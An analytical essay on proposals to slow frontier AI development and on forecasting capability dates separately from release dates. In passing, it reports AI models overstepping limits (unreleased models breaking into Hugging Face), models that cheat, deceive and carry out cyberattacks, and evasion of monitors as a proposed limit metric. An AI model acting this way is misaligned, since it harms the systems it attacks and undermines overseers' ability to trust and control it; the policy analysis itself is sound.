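*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before launching an advanced model.

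A rule that only delays public releases lengthens the release lag. It would not have affected Model 2, which Anthropic never planned to sell, and a developer could still use a blocked model in its own research. Keeping a model from customers prevents most of the harm if the worry is that criminals will use it to attack banks, but the danger that a model will act on its own begins during training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased at the time.

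### Proposals that would delay capabilities

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

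The letter would not move any date by itself. Mowshowitz stresses that it asks for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". That could still delay capabilities relative to what would otherwise happen. Another commentator, Samuel Hammond, expects that fully automated research would soon make as much progress each day as recently took three to six months. Compared with that very bold forecast, continuing at today's pace would be an enormous delay.

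Senator Bernie Sanders wrote a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg calling on them to pause AI development altogether. He reminded them that each of their companies had once promised to stop in certain circumstances.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also concerns capability dates. The Anthropic chief argued that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators would not delay anything directly, but without them companies could not easily check that rivals were keeping their promises.

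Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can cheat, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could spend an extra year or two studying them before much stronger ones exist. This is an argument for delaying capabilities, because holding back a finished model delays its public use without giving researchers more time before it exists.

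The essay is less clear about what companies should do. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models, not halting training. A company could do some of that after training, which would delay only the release. In the November sequel, Amodei separated the measures more clearly, listing risk assessment and testing alongside a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. The essay also rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

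Pachocki's plan has a more definite stopping point. As Davidmanheim quotes it, developers would agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not train past the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The delay could last a month or many years, depending on how quickly safety research reached that milestone.

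Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not claim to know what they will be. A model could pass through that range in about seven weeks at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured at OpenAI after February 2026, compared with about eleven months at the pace of the previous four years. Developers would therefore need to agree on a limit well before their models approached it.

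凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomed common measures but raised three objections to using loss as the limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also avoid the limit with almost no downside by changing its training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. And if companies could not improve pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

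These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed "other measurements". 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, how well it evades monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also thought loss was a good candidate for one of several measures.

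Another OpenAI proposal, September's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, covers the stage of training that loss misses. Under it, developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to *safety cases*, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, but it admits that this is still an aspiration. A firm requirement would affect capability dates, because a company without an adequate argument could not continue training.

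According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a bill still in discussion draft, would let the government require developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities and would put government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast as before, they would improve as much in those 18 months as they would have in three years at the earlier pace.

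### Would the public know less?

When a company stops releasing its best models, outsiders lose their main way of finding out what AI can do. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what is happening inside AI companies. Legislators might then base laws on models that are many months out of date, and people who defend computer systems might not know what kind of attack to expect.

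Developers could reply that they can publish information about a model without releasing it. Anthropic proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The public already knows about Model 2 from a risk report and about three other internal models from Kaplan's chart. Embedded evaluators could check these figures and report on incidents.

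This answers only part of the objection, because a company usually chooses what to disclose and when. Its own tests may also be inadequate. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident about the risks of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Customers often discover abilities that a developer did not know about, and a few evaluators can't replace millions of users. Limited releases like that of Mythos Preview are a compromise that lets some outsiders examine a model before criminals can use it, though the developer still chooses which outsiders get access.

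### Would a pause only hand over the lead?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In August, when OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic had not announced a pause, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if everyone else held back.

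When the leading company pauses, the date a capability is first reached slips by the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by any other company doesn't change that date. Suppose the leader is about to reach a capability and is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks late, and the company still gets there first, with about half its lead left. If it pauses for six months, the rival gets there after three months, so the capability is only three months late.

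(This assumes that the rival keeps to its old speed. It might slow down if it had been copying the leader's work, or speed up if it saw a chance to win.)

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, disputes that the companies are trapped. Irving argued that capabilities research at a frontier laboratory had become so dangerous that it was no longer rational for anyone to do it, and that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not think the situation had reached that point, but he was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

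The summer's events offer limited support for Irving's view. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses within two weeks of each other, and Nolan thought they now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. But if Anthropic's "several weeks" means three or more, its pause began before OpenAI announced anything. Both companies had also just had serious incidents, so each had reason to pause regardless of what the other did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions by individual companies.

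Some critics doubt that the leading companies want to slow down. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September, Musk and Altman had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. They give up nothing by doing so until somebody proposes a binding limit, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) notes that other forces are still pushing for faster development.

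Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace, because Anthropic was winning at the time and preparing to go public. A common speed limit could protect the leader by making it harder for others to catch up. Amodei answers that governments should impose the rules. Companies may need governments' help anyway, because some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult. Hammond suggests a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let companies share safety practices and enforce coordinated delays.

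No company's lead is long enough to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown. In late 2025 the ten best models were within a little over four months of each other, so a company that stopped alone could have delayed the next capability by about four months at most. To gain the time Amodei wants, nearly all the leading developers would have to slow down together, including those in China once they were close enough to take the lead.

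## What changes in a forecast when the two claims are separated?

A prediction that AI will match human experts by 2030 could mean that a developer will have built such a system by then, announced it, or released it to customers. Many forecasters don't say which they mean. The difference hardly matters for a forecast decades ahead, but it can decide whether a forecast for the next year or two comes true, because companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

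### Which date do forecasters have in mind?

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) since August of that year. The question is when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the answer depends on whichever happens last, normally the announcement. A secret system would not count, however capable it was. A developer could also announce a system but refuse to sell it, so the announcement date may not be the release date.

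The Manifold prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this question's criteria. Among other things, a single unified system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges and the system exchange text, images and audio. A developer busy using the system for research might not arrange such a test for months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that a company could reach without announcing them. Its scenario *AI 2027* depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, largely inside a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues' November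 update forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

Both milestones are capability dates because they depend only on what a company would do with a system it already has. If a company secretly automated its research in 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast would have been right, but the Metaculus question would still be unresolved.

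The release lag can't explain most of the gap between these forecasts. In March 2026 the Metaculus estimate was September 2032, according to a copy saved by the reference site Longterm Wiki. The November update puts the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The two milestones require different abilities, and the Metaculus estimate is older, but a gap of about five years is far longer than any known delay between building a model and announcing it. The forecasters mostly disagree about when developers will build such systems.

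The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave those odds for 2028 or earlier in an interview. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. That definition covers what the agent can do, not who can use it, so he probably means a capability date.

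The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that "we'll have" AIs as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. This is probably another capability date, because his argument is about AI speeding up research inside the companies, though "we" could mean either the public or humanity in general.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback will be strong enough to produce such systems soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also reports that his median date for "full automation" is 2040. It isn't clear whether that is the date when AI will be able to do all the work or the date when it will actually be doing it, and the two could be years apart.

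| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Date it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus community**, March 2026 | General AI system | September 2032 | Announcement |
| **AI Futures Project**, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Capability |
| **AI Futures Project**, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Capability |
| **Legg** | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | Probably capability |
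| **Patel**, November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Probably capability |
| **Erdil**, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | Capability |
| **Erdil**, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Unclear |

The choice between completion date and release date matters most when a forecast has a near deadline. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. If a company finished the first such model in December 2027 but released it in February 2028, the forecast would be correct only if judged by the completion date.

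### A nine-month error

Suppose that developers will reach some threshold after another 36 months of work at their present pace. Over the past two years they have cut their release lag from seven months to one, so progress by release date has looked 1.33 times as fast as it was. A forecaster who expects the public trend to continue predicts that the threshold is

36 / 1.33 = 27 months

away, which is nine months too early. For the forecast to come true without faster work, developers would have to release the model nine months before they finished it.

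The error grows with the distance to the threshold, because the forecast is always a quarter shorter than the true wait. If the threshold were ten years away, the forecast would be two and a half years too early. A growing lag makes the forecast too late instead. If developers had started holding models longer before release, so that public progress looked only 0.8 times as fast as actual progress, the same forecaster would predict 45 months instead of 36.

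A forecaster who correctly identifies a speed-up in AI capabilities can still go wrong by expecting it to last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every seven. It predicts that the old pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power. After two years at the faster pace, AI could still handle tasks about ten times as long as it otherwise would have, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old pace. Developers keep that gain even if they slow down afterwards, whereas cutting the release lag does not make AI more capable.

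The forecaster therefore has to find out whether the work itself sped up and, if so, whether it will stay fast. METR's finding about Anthropic is good evidence of a real speed-up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. A threshold 36 months away at the old pace would be 19 months away at METR's main estimate of 1.9 times, and 26 months away at the 1.4 times it found when it included other companies' models. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times puts the threshold anywhere from 33 to 12 months away. That spread is much larger than any likely change in the release lag. As for whether the faster pace will last, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

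Some forecasters adjust an old forecast by comparing its predictions with what has happened since. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than during 2027. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had measured only released models while the lag was growing as in the example above, the true pace would have been 81 per cent, and the jump would begin around mid-2027. In the August update, the AI Futures Project began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models, instead of using one number for both.

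Mixing the two kinds of date can also distort a forecast's data. The August update extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Anthropic's surveys put it at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview. The forecasters track uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, which rose from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings. Each doubling took about 54 days if the period ends on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about 42 if it ends on 24 February, when Anthropic began using the model internally. The second figure makes the trend look too fast because it measures from Sonnet 4.5's launch to Mythos Preview's first internal use, and staff had presumably been using Sonnet 4.5 before its launch as well.

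Kokotajlo used a slower estimate, in which uplift minus one doubles every five months, starting from a current uplift of 2. An Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. An error like the one above would make the doubling time about a fifth shorter and bring the forecast forward by four to five months.

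### How to forecast the two dates separately

A forecaster can avoid these errors by estimating the capability date and the release lag separately, then adding them. The first step is to name an ability and estimate how far the leading developer is from it. Much of the evidence covers only models the public can use, and this is true of the November evaluations in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If the developer finished its best public model three months ago and has kept working, it is about three months closer to the ability than its public models indicate.

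The capability date then depends on how fast the developer improves its models. Racing can change that pace if it leads the developer to buy more chips, hire more people or use AI more heavily in its own research.

The lag between capability and deployment needs its own estimate, which should cover how long testing takes, whether the government has to approve the launch, and whether the company wants to sell the model at all. Racing usually shortens the lag because companies cut tests or end a period of restraint. But it could lengthen the lag for an AI that does research, if the company keeps it to itself to stay ahead.

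The estimates of when a capability arrives and how long its release lags behind have to assume the same level of rivalry. In an earlier example, strong rivalry cut the wait for a capability from 66 months to 60. Suppose it also cuts the lag before release from seven months to one. Release comes after 61 months with strong rivalry and 73 without it. Half of that one-year difference comes from faster development and half from the shorter lag. A forecaster who added the seven-month lag to the 60-month wait would get 67 months, which is wrong in both cases.

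Published forecasts can already include assumptions about racing. In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Subtracting more months from these dates for racing would count it twice, and some months may need to be added for pauses like Anthropic's.

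Uncertainty about the lag matters more for forecasts of the near future. Suppose that a capability is 36 months away, give or take 12, and that the lag is three months, give or take three. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the release date is

√(12² + 3²) = 12.4 months

so nearly all of it comes from the capability date. If the capability is 12 months away, give or take four, and the lag is six months, give or take six, the uncertainty is 7.2 months and most of it comes from the lag.

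Since a company may never release a system, the result is best stated as a probability of release by a certain date. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Suppose that, if it exists by then, there is a 60 per cent chance that outsiders can already use it. The chance of public access before 2028 is then 21 to 39 per cent.

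### How should a forecaster react to news?

If a company cuts its testing from six weeks to five days, a forecaster should move the release date about five weeks earlier and leave the capability date alone. Later releases also come about five weeks earlier if the company keeps its tests short. The next model's capability date changes only if staff previously had to wait for the tests to finish before using the current model, or if the company now builds faster for other reasons. The cut might mean the company will also spend more to beat its rivals, but the forecaster should adjust for that only on evidence about spending.

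**A company orders a very large number of chips.** This can bring a capability forward, but only the unexpected part of the order counts, because a forecast that computing power will grow 4-fold a year already assumes many large orders. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year and the order gives the leading developer 20 per cent more computing power than expected, the saving is

ln 1.2 / ln 24 = 0.057 years

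or about three weeks. The saving is smaller if the chips would otherwise have gone to a close rival. Chips that arrive in 18 months have no effect on a capability due in 12. If the company plans to use them to serve customers, they might shorten the wait for general access without bringing any capability forward.

**A company reveals a strong model but won't release it.** The capability date moves earlier, while the release date may move later. Suppose a forecaster expects a company to build a certain capability in month 10 and release it in month 12. In month 4, the company reveals that it already has the capability but will hold the model back for a year. The capability date is at least six months earlier than forecast, and the release date is four months later. Someone watching only launches would conclude that progress had slowed. If staff will use the model in their research more than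 the forecast assumed, the next capability date may also need to move slightly earlier.

### How much warning would outsiders get?

Warning time runs from when outsiders learn that a dangerous ability exists, or soon will, to when it could first do harm. Criminals generally can't misuse a product until it is released, but an AI that acts on its own, or speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control, could do harm once the developer has it, and sometimes during training.

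A long lag therefore gives outsiders time to prepare for misuse, provided they know about the model, but none to prepare for harm from internal use. With a lag of six months, the warning times would be:

| When outsiders find out | Warning of misuse by customers | Warning of harm from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| **Three months before the developer finishes the model** | 9 months | 3 months |
| **One month after it finishes the model** | 5 months | None, a month too late |
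| **At release** | None | None, six months too late |

If racing cuts the lag from six months to one, defenders who learned of the model when the developer finished it have five fewer months to fix software or warn banks. If racing brings the capability date forward instead, everyone has less time to prepare for both dangers.

Longer testing before release can help limit misuse, but it comes too late for harm that begins with internal use. To address that harm, outsiders need information about unfinished models and trends inside the companies. So far, this information has arrived late. For example, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research on 5 November, 16 weeks after the 15 July date to which the conclusion applied.

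Inside information can also change forecasts by more than any likely change in the release lag. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and METR's report was the biggest single reason. According to Lifland and colleagues, even under their most aggressive model, there had been less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times by November. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Outsiders following only public models would have had even less reason to expect it.

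When the forecasters adjusted their model to match METR's estimate, its median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027, which was three months after the forecast was published. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. If these forecasts are right, a law like the SAFE AI Act would probably come too late to regulate the arrival of such a system, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

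Outsiders might not learn from a release everything the developer can do with the same model. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates very roughly that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A company could therefore automate research with a model that seems much less impressive to a monthly subscriber.

### When would the economy change?

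Most economic effects need a release and then a further period in which businesses learn to use the system:

date of economic effect = capability date + release lag + adoption lag

Cutting five weeks from testing makes little difference to this date if adoption takes five years. Developing a capability faster could matter more, because a company that has it two years sooner could also sell it two years sooner.

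A released model may still be unable to do a whole job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that current models lack basic abilities to learn, so people who think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work misunderstand what automating a job involves. Patel can therefore expect AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years without expecting today's products to replace most office workers.

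Economic forecasts that use scores from internal models need particular care. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown 10-fold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the index was rising by about 15 points a year. If a company holds a model for six months, its products are about 7.5 points behind its internal models. Someone who put the internal score into a formula based on products already on sale would overestimate revenue by a factor of

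10^(7.5/15) = 3.2

A developer can profit from a model without releasing it, for example by using it to design drugs or cut its own costs, so some of the economic effect could begin soon after the capability date.

### If early releases pay for later models

A critic could object that the two dates depend on each other too much to forecast separately, because early sales can help pay for the next model. Todd calls this a "flywheel", in which more revenue means more money for computing power.

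The objection is correct for a series of models, though not for a single one. A forecaster can allow for it by adding a term to the next model's capability date:

new estimate = old estimate − p × (months by which the last launch came early)

Here p is the share of the time saved on one launch that carries over to the next capability date. In the earlier example, launching two months early saved five or six days on the next model if the company had only the revenue from extra sales to spend, so p was about 0.1. If investors responded with much more money, it saved about a month and a half, so p was about 0.75. If the company also tests the next model for five weeks less, that model's release moves up by another five weeks.

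In the extreme case, a company could not start a model until sales of the previous one had begun to fund it. Then p would be 1 and the time saved on each release would add up. Cutting five months from each lag would bring the tenth model's capability date forward by 45 months, because nine releases come before it. The leading developers are far from this case, since they have investors and work on several models at once.

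A forecast can easily count the same money several times. A forecaster who uses p to allow for an early launch should not also raise the estimate of computing power when the company spends the proceeds on chips. Launches at the usual pace need no adjustment, because their revenue already helped pay for past growth in computing power.

Forecasts can also use revenue as a measure of ability. The August update uses it as one of three ways to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. If a company's revenue jumps because it released a finished model two months early, this method would treat the jump as a sign of greater ability, although the company has built nothing new. The forecaster should first remove the effect of the earlier launch from revenue, then count any extra chips the money buys as a cause of later progress.
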